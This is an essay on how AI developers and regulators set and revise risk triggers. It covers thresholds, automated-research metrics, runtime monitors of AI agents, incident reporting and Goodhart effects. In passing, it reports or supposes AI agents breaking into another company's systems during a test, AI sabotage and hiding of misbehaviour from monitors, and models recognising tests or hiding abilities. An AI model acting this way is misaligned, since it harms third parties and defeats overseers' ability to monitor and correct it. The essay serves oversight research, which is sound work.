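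Anthropic used to specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It stopped in 2024 because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It now has to argue that a model is safe enough, using the best evidence available at the time. This makes sense while testing methods are improving quickly, but an outsider can't check an argument as easily as a score. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good assessment.

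A model may also cross a threshold between tests. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below the real one, meant to give warning before the next round of testing. Anthropic's first policy required a similar buffer, with tests showing that a model would stay below the threshold even if it were scaled up sixfold. Anthropic (2026) reports that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the sixfold requirement with informal estimates of how much a model would improve with further work.

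### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Even many failed attempts at a dangerous task provide only limited reassurance. If a model's true success rate is *r*, the chance that it fails *n* independent tasks in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. After 20 straight failures, a success rate of 14% is still consistent with the results at the usual 5% level. Testers would need 299 straight failures to rule out a success rate of 1% or more at the same level. Even then, the result would apply only to similar tasks, and only if the model was doing its best, which is doubtful for a model that recognises tests.

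Developers have responded by acting when they cannot rule out a danger, without waiting to establish it. Suppose that safeguards cause a loss of 5 and remove the danger, and that releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss of 100. The safeguards are worth having if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. If the evidence leaves a set of probabilities from 1% to 40%, a developer that required proof of danger would wait, because the bottom of the range is below 5%, while a developer that had to rule out the danger would act, because the top is above 5%.

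Acting is the better choice here under both cautious rules. It costs 5, while waiting has an expected loss of up to 40. The greatest expected regret is 4 from acting and 35 from waiting. If the safeguards cost 50, waiting would be better, because 50 is more than the expected loss from waiting anywhere in the range. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a sensible standard for precautions that cost little compared with the harm, but a poor one for justifying precautions regardless of cost.

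Anthropic used this standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before establishing that the model needed them. OpenAI's 2026 decision about GPT-6 Astra is a more detailed example. OpenAI classes a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

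On 7 August, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use in which Astra could take actions.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar standard for individual alarms. When the monitors report a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computation used by the activities it covered.

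Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs code in a web browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

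OpenAI later judged that the August warning was correct. By acting on it instead of waiting for proof, the company had stricter controls in place 25 days earlier. But one correct warning isn't enough to estimate how often the standard produces false ones. The trigger also caused only part of the slowdown. OpenAI had paused some training because of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

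As models improve, developers may become unable to rule out a danger for any new model. The trigger would then fire every time and no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic came close to this in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This replaced a signal that was hard to judge with an easier one, and the response took little enough effort to apply every time. This solution would not work if the response were to stop development.

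### Anthropic's test for a doubling of AI progress

Anthropic has since rewritten its threshold for automated research. In the version of July 2026, a model can cross it in two ways. One is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, for which Anthropic sets two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
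2. It is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computers, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computation and the efficiency of their methods each year, which together have the effect of a ninefold increase in computation. Doubling that rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

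The July revision settled a hypothetical case that earlier versions had left unclear. In it, progress would have slowed to a threefold increase a year without help from AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. This doubles the rate of progress, since two years of threefold increases now happen in one (3 × 3 = 9), but the trend would look unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate.

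This is reasonable if the threshold is meant only to catch runaway progress. But a company could also come to depend heavily on AI researchers without crossing it. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown, for example, progress could accelerate sharply once the shortage ended, and the trigger would have given no warning.

The test is also difficult to apply. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without automated research, so Anthropic has to estimate it. Models also keep advancing while evidence accumulates. At the doubled rate, if an overseer watched the trend for six months before acting, models would advance by a normal year's progress in the meantime. Anthropic reduces this problem by allowing itself to act on an expected doubling. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that earlier or easier thresholds might help. More detailed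 metrics of automated research could supply them.

### Pairing a risk indicator with a control indicator

The triggers described so far give more detail on when to respond than on how strongly. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to specify both. A developer or regulator starts with a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it will accept. It then chooses a risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a control indicator, which measures how well safeguards work. When the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching level. If it can't, development stops until it can.

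One of their examples of a tolerance is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Suppose that *N* groups a year seek a model's help with such an attack, that safeguards block a share *k* of them, and that each group that gets help succeeds with probability *s*. The expected number of successful attacks is

*N* × *s* × (1 − *k*).

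Keeping this at or below 0.1, which corresponds to a chance of about 10%, requires

*k* ≥ 1 − 0.1/(*N* × *s*).

With 20 groups and a 5% chance of success for each, safeguards have to block at least 90% of the groups. If a higher score on the hacking tasks implies that the chance of success has risen to 20%, they have to block at least 97.5%. Campos and colleagues describe this as a three-way relationship, in which an overseer who fixes any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold also determines the third.

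The calculation is simple if the overseer knows *N* and *s*, but under Knightian uncertainty it doesn't know them. If the number of groups could be anywhere from 2 to 200, and each still has a 5% chance of success, the required level ranges from 0% to 99%. The same tolerance could therefore justify no safeguards or safeguards that nobody knows how to build. The overseer could plan for the top of the range, but its choice of range would then matter more than the tolerance.

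Campos and colleagues would fill the gap with structured surveys of experts. For instance, they would ask which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. The answers would tie a test score to a specific harm, but they would still be estimates in Knight's sense. By contrast, aviation, which they use as a template, has both a tolerance of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and a long record of flights.

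The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues also agreed that the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk thresholds hard to set (1.23). They wanted thresholds to inform release decisions (1.22), but were neutral on whether crossing one should settle the decision (0.00).

The best argument for stating a tolerance anyway is that developers already have one. As Campos and colleagues point out, a company implicitly accepts whatever risk remains after it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can't see what that risk is. If the company had to publish its values for *N* and *s*, critics could dispute them.

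When OpenAI released Astra, it published a control indicator but did not say what level the indicator had to reach. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick the model into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded only that its safeguards as a whole sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Whether 91.5% is high enough depends partly on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, but any required refusal rate still depends on assumptions of this sort.

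An overseer could keep the paired indicators but drop the tolerance. It could instead require the best safeguards that developers have shown to work at each level of ability, and raise the requirement as safeguards improve. This would avoid the invented probabilities, but the overseer could no longer claim that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Whether the response binds

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The complete rewrite that Anthropic (2026) announced in February separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. For automated research, for example, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even a government-backed group could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to carry out ambitious security research,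 log and analyse all critical AI development work, test its safeguards and publish the results. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone.

The policy still contains commitments to delay, but they depend on competitors. The table shows what Anthropic has promised to do if it develops a model that crosses the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Commitment on delay |
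|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | None |

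Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't promised to. The model and its test results could be identical in all three rows, yet Anthropic would have to delay only in the first two. Even with a precise threshold, then, an outsider could predict little about what Anthropic will do when a model crosses it.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument has some force for harms that people could cause just as easily with a rival's model. It applies less well to harms that begin inside the company, such as sabotage by its own AI systems, because a pause would remove that source of danger whatever competitors did.

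The new conditions also reverse the "cannot rule out" standard. OpenAI took precautions with Astra because it was uncertain, but Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to tell, and in those cases the commitments leave it free to proceed. OpenAI's framework also says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

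Anthropic's firmer commitments now mostly concern information. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Outside experts must review a report that covers a model above the automated research threshold if the public version omits important information. These duties give outsiders more to judge than a threshold alone would, but a company can fulfil all of them and still release the model. The roughly annual outside audit checks compliance, not whether the company's decisions were safe.

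The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted more than this. They agreed that a company should pause development and deployment if a model crosses a capability threshold and the company can't put adequate safeguards in place (0.83). Companies do sometimes withhold models voluntarily. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, but the developer writes that framework, so the state cannot use it to enforce a pause the developer never promised.

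## Fine-grained monitoring and its use in revising triggers

Developers usually check the triggers described above at a few points in a model's life, such as before release. An overseer who relies on them learns little about how a developer works between checks, including how much of its research is done by AI systems and how carefully people check the results. A developer could halve its team of reviewers without any model crossing a threshold. Detailed monitoring can fill some of these gaps and can also show that a trigger has stopped working as intended.

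### Fourteen measures of automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI systems have taken over AI research. Much of the paper concerns the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap by producing more work than people can check, or narrow it by giving people more time to check it.

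| Metric | What it measures | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of research skill | How well a model does tasks such as replicating a paper | Developers and outside testers | Real research is messier than a test |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Which of the three does a research task best | Whoever runs the trial | Results depend on the participants' skill |
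| Sabotage drills | Share of staged sabotage attempts that the company's oversight catches | Developer | A model told to sabotage may act differently from one that chooses to |
| Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or exploit a scoring rule | Developers and outside testers | A model may recognise the test |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given score | Developer, with outside estimates | Gains may have causes other than AI's help |
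| Staff surveys | How much time staff think AI saves them | Developer | People misjudge their own speed |
| AI in major decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Developer | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research, on directing AI and on reviewing its work | Developer | Hours don't show how closely people pay attention |
| Defects in AI's work | Share of outputs with faults, by level of review | Developer | Nobody counts the faults that nobody finds |
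| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research or hide misbehaviour | Developer | Successful concealment lowers the count |
| Headcount and performance | Number of researchers and the spread in what they achieve | Developer, partly public | Hiring also follows funding and the job market |
| Uses of compute | Split between training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Developer, with outside estimates | Customer demand also changes the split |
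| Capital share | Spending on computation as a share of the research budget | Developer | It also rises when chips cost more |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Developer | Staff may approve requests without reading them |

Developers hold most of this data, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that outside organisations collect some of the data themselves, and that governments set up confidential reporting for the figures companies least want rivals to see. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could then check internal figures that outsiders otherwise have to take on trust.

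Some of the metrics can mislead on their own. Suppose AI systems write 1,000 pieces of code in one quarter and 5% are faulty. Staff review 80% of the code and notice 70% of the faults in what they review, so they find 28 faults and 22 get through. In the next quarter only 3% of the code is faulty, but the AI systems write 3,000 pieces and staff have time to review only 30%. At the same detection rate, staff find 19 faults and 71 get through. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the later worked examples unless a source is named.) A manager who counts only the faults found would think that things had improved. Chan and colleagues would have the company record how closely people reviewed each output, which would show the manager that review had fallen sharply.

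Equal steps in a metric can also represent very unequal steps in risk. Suppose research tasks follow one another and AI does a share *s* of them in almost no time, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − *s*).

Automating 50% of research work would speed research up by a factor of 2, automating 90% by a factor of 10, and automating 95% by a factor of 20. The step from 90% to 95% doubles the speed of research, although it looks minor on a chart. Real research would speed up less, because experiments take computer time no matter how quickly they are designed. But Chan and colleagues describe the same danger, in which one remaining human task holds everything back and automating it barely changes the metrics.

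They also concede that many of the metrics record automation only after it has happened. Tests of research skill can give earlier warning, but it's hard to predict from a test score how much of a company's work a model will take over.

### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no person in the loop). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

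The index covers real work, which is its main advantage over public tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that benchmarks measure what AI systems can do, but not how much those systems speed up AI development.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI they used. A separate Claude model then assigned the automation levels.

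Having Claude rate Claude creates a possible shared blind spot. Suppose the true share of AI-led work is *s*, and the rater wrongly promotes a share *f* of the other tasks to level 4 and wrongly demotes a share *m* of the AI-led ones. The index then reads

*s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*.

If both error rates were 10%, a reading of 26% would correspond to a true share of 20%. But with errors that large, the February reading would have been at least 10% even if Claude had led nothing. So if Anthropic rated both months the same way, a constant error cannot explain the rise. A growing error could explain part of it, because as more tasks reached level 3, more would have been near the border with level 4, where a lenient rater makes the most difference. Outsiders could test this by grading a random sample of the tasks themselves. With 300 tasks, their estimate would usually fall within about five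 percentage points of the result of grading them all.

Anthropic also published how it divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computation used for AI research, and about 12% of the part that AI systems directed. IT之家 reports Anthropic's caution that safety research often needs less computation than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure effort directly. The trend would be more useful, since a fall from 6% to 2% would be hard to dismiss.

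### Metrics without limits

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) object that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its published figures would trigger limits. For example, nobody has said what should happen if Claude leads 40% of the work, or 80%. Bodkin and colleagues also criticise the metrics of Chan and colleagues as lagging proxies that give no clear point at which automation has gone too far.

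They add that none of the companies' metrics shows whether staff understand the work. At level 4, a person must supervise the AI and approve its output, but can do both without understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which software developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the library less well afterwards.

They propose a trigger based on understanding. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the explanation fell below a minimum grade, work on that research and any release that depended on it would stop until the team fixed the problem. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

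The auditors could examine only a sample of the work, but that would usually be enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If staff fail to understand 20% of the work, ten audits chosen at random have an 89% chance of finding at least one case. If staff fail to understand 5%, the chance is 40%, so the audits could easily miss an isolated failure, even an important one.

The objection seems right, since a company can publish a worrying number every quarter and carry on as before. But a comprehension audit also needs a pass mark, and its designers have to choose one without a record of past disasters. A team that fully understands its work may also be building something dangerous. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one AI researcher worried that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the underlying risk. I think there is good reason to keep the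 detailed metrics alongside any audit, because they may reveal a problem that the audit misses when staff can explain it well.

### Monitoring systems while they run

Anthropic's report also covered the AI agents that do its research. According to Mint, about 30,000 were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed. A second monitor examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these go to people, few enough to avoid the alarm overload discussed earlier.

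A blocking rate of one in 47,000 is about 21,000 blocked decisions per billion. If a tenth of those were dangerous, a monitor that catches 80% of dangerous decisions missed about 500, while one that catches 20% missed about 8,500. The blocking rate is the same in both cases, so an overseer also needs the results of sabotage drills, which Chan and colleagues include in their list, to estimate how much the monitor misses.

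A similar problem arises when people correct an AI system's mistakes before anyone measures its output. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors,

final success rate = raw success rate + (1 − raw success rate) × *c*.

In Azevedo's example, the AI system gets 66.7% of tasks right and reviewers catch 70% of its errors. The final success rate is 90%, which makes the system look 35% more competent than it is.

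Masking can completely hide a decline in the system's performance. A system that succeeds 80% of the time, with reviewers who catch half of its errors, also delivers 90%. If the system's success rate fell from 80% to 66.7% while the reviewers' catch rate rose from 50% to 70%, the final figure would still be 90%. A manager who saw a steady 90% might decide that the system no longer needed reviewers and remove them, and quality would then drop to 66.7%. Azevedo therefore argues that decisions about how much freedom to give an AI system should depend on its success rate before correction, which requires the company to log quality both before and after correction.

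Even the first log can overstate the raw success rate, because reviewers can miss errors. In Azevedo's example, they find errors in about 23% of outputs, but the raw success rate is lower than the remaining 77% if some of those outputs contain errors they missed. The company can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting known ones, as with the alarm filter described earlier.

If readings change gradually, an overseer can try to act before they reach a limit. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent screens 500 loan applications and slowly becomes biased against a minority group. The gap between the groups' rejection rates grows steadily from zero to 26 percentage points, passing the limit of 25.

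| Event | Application number |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring leads to a response | 300 |
| An ordinary statistical test detects the bias | about 408 |
| The gap enters the warning zone | about 457 |
| The gap crosses the limit | about 481 |

Continuous monitoring gives a warning 108 applications earlier than the statistical test and 181 earlier than the limit itself. These figures come from assumed numbers, not measurements of a real system. The monitor responds earlier than the test because it responds to weaker evidence. At application 300 the gap was about 16 points, but the minority group had only about 36 applicants, and an equally large gap would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

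Averaging can hide a failing measure among healthy ones, as with the composite scores discussed earlier. Marín and Chaudhary combine fairness with two other measures in an overall index of the agent's health. At application 300, the trend in this index predicted failure after another 1,219 applications, although the fairness limit was only 181 applications away.

Another approach is to estimate the risk itself from a system's behaviour. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) defines risk as expected loss. Its monitor starts with prior beliefs about the system's data, hardware and model and updates them as the system runs, rather than observing the probabilities of the outcomes.

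Experience soon corrects a bad prior about frequent errors, but it may not correct one about rare catastrophes. Suppose one analyst begins as if she had seen one disaster in 1,000 earlier uses, and another as if he had seen one in 100,000. After 1,000 further uses without a disaster, her estimate is one in 2,000 and his is one in 101,000. They still differ by a factor of about 50, almost entirely because of their starting assumptions. The method requires probabilities that are missing under Knightian uncertainty.

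### Incident reports

An overseer can also learn from harm that has already happened. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must report these incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

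This leaves several gaps. The definition requires harm, so a company need not report a near miss, such as a dangerous action that its monitor blocked. Near misses are far more common than disasters, and an overseer would learn more from them in a year. The provider of a high-risk system also has to report once it finds a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This is hard to judge if, for example, a criminal used several AI models and none of them clearly made the difference.

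The Act mainly concerns products that companies put on the market, so it is less clear what a developer must report about a model it uses only internally. Bodkin and colleagues criticise rules that take effect only at public release, since some of the most prominent incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models. Another problem is that a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

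The number of reports is also hard to interpret. It may rise because AI systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them or because companies have become more willing to report. An overseer should compare the number of reports with the amount of use and read the individual reports, which may describe a kind of failure that no signal covers.

### Signs that a trigger is out of date

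Incident reports and detailed metrics can show that a trigger has stopped working, even when there are too few cases to design a better one. Suppose a developer claims that its triggers fire before 90% of serious incidents. Five unrelated incidents occur in a year, and no trigger fires before three of them. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more misses would be about 0.9%, so the overseer could reject the claim on the basis of these five cases.

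Metrics can also help an overseer work out a new threshold. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two to keep covering models with that ability. The overseer would get the actual rate from the compute-efficiency metric of Chan and colleagues.

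However, an overseer that wants to examine only the most capable models at any given time would have to raise the threshold as developers use more compute for training. The same data therefore supports opposite revisions, depending on the threshold's purpose. An overseer that did not record why it chose 10²⁵ will struggle to tell which revision is right.

### Signposts and lead times

Planners in other fields have ways to write those reasons down. James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes a method that he and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, originally for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick those that could fail during its lifetime and would force them to change it. For each one, they choose a signpost, an event or reading that would show the assumption was failing. They also look for ways to keep the assumption true and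 to prepare in case it fails.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, add a sequence of responses. In their field, water management, nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, but a planner can still work out how high it would have to rise before an existing barrier became inadequate, what could replace the barrier and how long the replacement would take to build. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018) consider which measurements would give Dutch planners enough warning. The most important signal isn't always the best one to monitor. Extreme river floods, for instance, are so irregular that a change in their frequency could take decades to detect.

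The method suits Knightian uncertainty because planners don't need the probability of each future. They need to know when the current plan would fail and how quickly they could replace it. Applied to AI oversight, part of such a list might look like this:

| Assumption | Signal | Response if it fails | Time the response needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can check the research that AI leads | Share of research that AI leads | Bring in independent reviewers | 6 months |
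| The compute threshold covers every highly capable model | Test scores of models below the threshold | Lower the threshold | 12 months |
| The monitor catches most sabotage by AI agents | Share of staged attempts caught | Remove the agents' permissions | 1 day |

If a signal rises at a steady rate, the overseer should start the response at

trigger = failure point − rate × lead time.

The lead time includes the time to collect the data and make a decision, as well as the time to carry out the response.

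To apply this to the first row, the overseer needs a point at which the assumption fails. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that planners should reconsider their expectations of slow progress if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. (The report discloses that language models wrote most of its first draft.) It gives no calculation for the 50% figure, but the figure will serve as an example. Anthropic's index rose from about 1% to 26% in six months, or roughly 4 points a month. At that rate, an overseer who needs six months of lead time should start bringing in reviewers at about 25%, which Anthropic had already passed in August.

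The share may not rise steadily, though. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If Anthropic's two readings lie on a logistic curve, the standard S-shaped curve, the share would reach 50% less than two months after August, and an overseer who needed six months would have had to start when the share was about 3%. Two readings are too few to show whether the rise is steady or S-shaped.

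| Lead time | Trigger if the rise is steady | Trigger if it follows the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 3% |
| 1 month | 46% | 36% |

The overseer can reduce this problem by shortening the lead time. If it recruits and trains the reviewers in advance so that they can start within a month, the two triggers are much closer together and the choice of curve matters less. The overseer can prepare its response now, and doing so may therefore be worth more than a better forecast.

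Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI advances as quickly as some forecasters expect. On either curve, an overseer who read Anthropic's index only once a year could see it at 1% one February and above 50% the next.

### Tests that expire

A signal can become useless while the risk it tracks keeps growing. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to compare models. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The test can no longer distinguish between the best models because they solve nearly every problem.

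The useful period was shorter than those 14 months. If the best score followed an S-shaped curve between the two readings, it took about nine months to climb from 10% to 90%. An overseer who needed nine months to build a replacement would have had to start when the score was about 10%, while the test still looked nearly impossible. Actual scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so the warning period could have been shorter still.

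The test also changed. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems, down from 50, after a correction that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. An overseer who had set a threshold of 80% on the original test would have had to reinterpret it for the corrected one. Errors in the answers can also make a high threshold impossible to reach. If a quarter of the official answers were wrong, a perfect model would score only 75%, and the trigger would never fire.

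Other tests have saturated in much the same way. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of published research, models scored about 20% in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later, according to *When AI builds itself*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests that their designers expected to last for years but that models saturated within months. A saturated test still has a minor use, since a new model that does badly on it may be hiding its abilities.

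Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month, generate questions as the test runs, or keep questions secret. These tests stay useful longer but make it harder to keep a fixed threshold, because a score of 60% in March may not mean the same as 60% in April. Testers can repeat some secret questions in each round to put the scores on a common scale, although those questions will eventually leak or become too easy.

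### The cost of changing a trigger

If signals become outdated this fast, an overseer will have to revise its triggers often. Each revision takes staff time and makes new readings harder to compare with earlier ones. Developers also need stable rules to plan by, since training a large model takes months and a threshold might change before they finish.

A greater danger is that someone will loosen a trigger because it is about to fire. At that point the company knows exactly what it will lose by responding, while the harm it might prevent is still uncertain. There will usually be a credible argument for the change, because every threshold rests partly on judgement and most tests have known flaws. A company can also weaken the response without moving the threshold, as Anthropic did when it made its commitments to delay depend on its competitors.

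Marín and Chaudhary deal with this by letting the software tighten its own thresholds but allowing only a person to loosen them. They argue that a mistaken restriction is disruptive but reversible, whereas the harm from a mistaken relaxation may be permanent. This rule also means an attacker can't trick the software into loosening its thresholds.

A rule that only tightens has its own bias. Suppose an overseer reviews a threshold every quarter for three years, each time estimating the right level with a random error. If the overseer changes the threshold only when the new estimate is lower, it ends up with the lowest of the 12 estimates, which is on average about 1.6 standard deviations below the right level. The trigger would then produce many false alarms, and people might stop taking it seriously. Marín and Chaudhary accept that their software can't correct excessive restrictions by itself.

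Overseers therefore need some way to loosen triggers, but loosening should be slower than tightening. They could require a notice period before any loosening takes effect. The period should extend further ahead than a developer can predict the trigger firing. If a signal rises by 4 points a month and the notice period is six months, a developer would have to request the change while the reading was still 24 points below the threshold for the change to take effect in time. At that point, the developer would have less reason to expect to benefit from it.

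An overseer can't wait six months to deal with a trigger that is plainly broken, such as one based on a test with errors in its answer key. The overseer could suspend the trigger at once if the developer takes a similarly strong precaution in the meantime, such as limiting the model to a small group of users. The developer would then gain little by claiming that a sound test was broken.

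## How companies respond to a published monitoring rule

A developer that expects a trigger to fire can ask the overseer to loosen it, or can change the signal's reading. The calculations so far mostly assume that companies behave as they did before the overseer attached a response to a signal. Companies that know the rule may behave differently, and economists have described three ways in which this can undermine the rule.

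### Why a signal changes once it matters

Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that governments can't predict the effects of a new policy from statistical patterns observed under an old one, because people respond differently to the new policy. Suppose past records show that misuse of AI models usually begins about two months after public release, so a regulator schedules its checks for then. The regulator also starts to require long tests before release, so companies use new models internally for longer, and the first incidents happen inside the company. The checks then come too late, even though no one has deceived the regulator and every reading is accurate.

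Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations and the impact on financial stability*, apply Lucas's argument to finance. They expect it to matter little for day-to-day supervision, where records are plentiful and the rules rarely change, but much more for preventing financial crises, which occur in a typical rich country in about one year out of 43. How the authorities handle one crisis also changes how banks act in the next, so the few crises on record are a poor guide to future ones.

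Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made a related point in 1975 when he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Frankel and Kartik, 2019, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*). People usually shorten this to say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the company changes the signal itself. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse questions that resemble the regulator's test. This improves the score but leaves the model just as dangerous when someone words the question differently.

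Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the third mechanism in 1991. If an employer rewards some tasks and can't measure others, workers move their effort to the rewarded ones. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching clear speech. This can happen without anyone faking results, and performance on the measured task may really improve.

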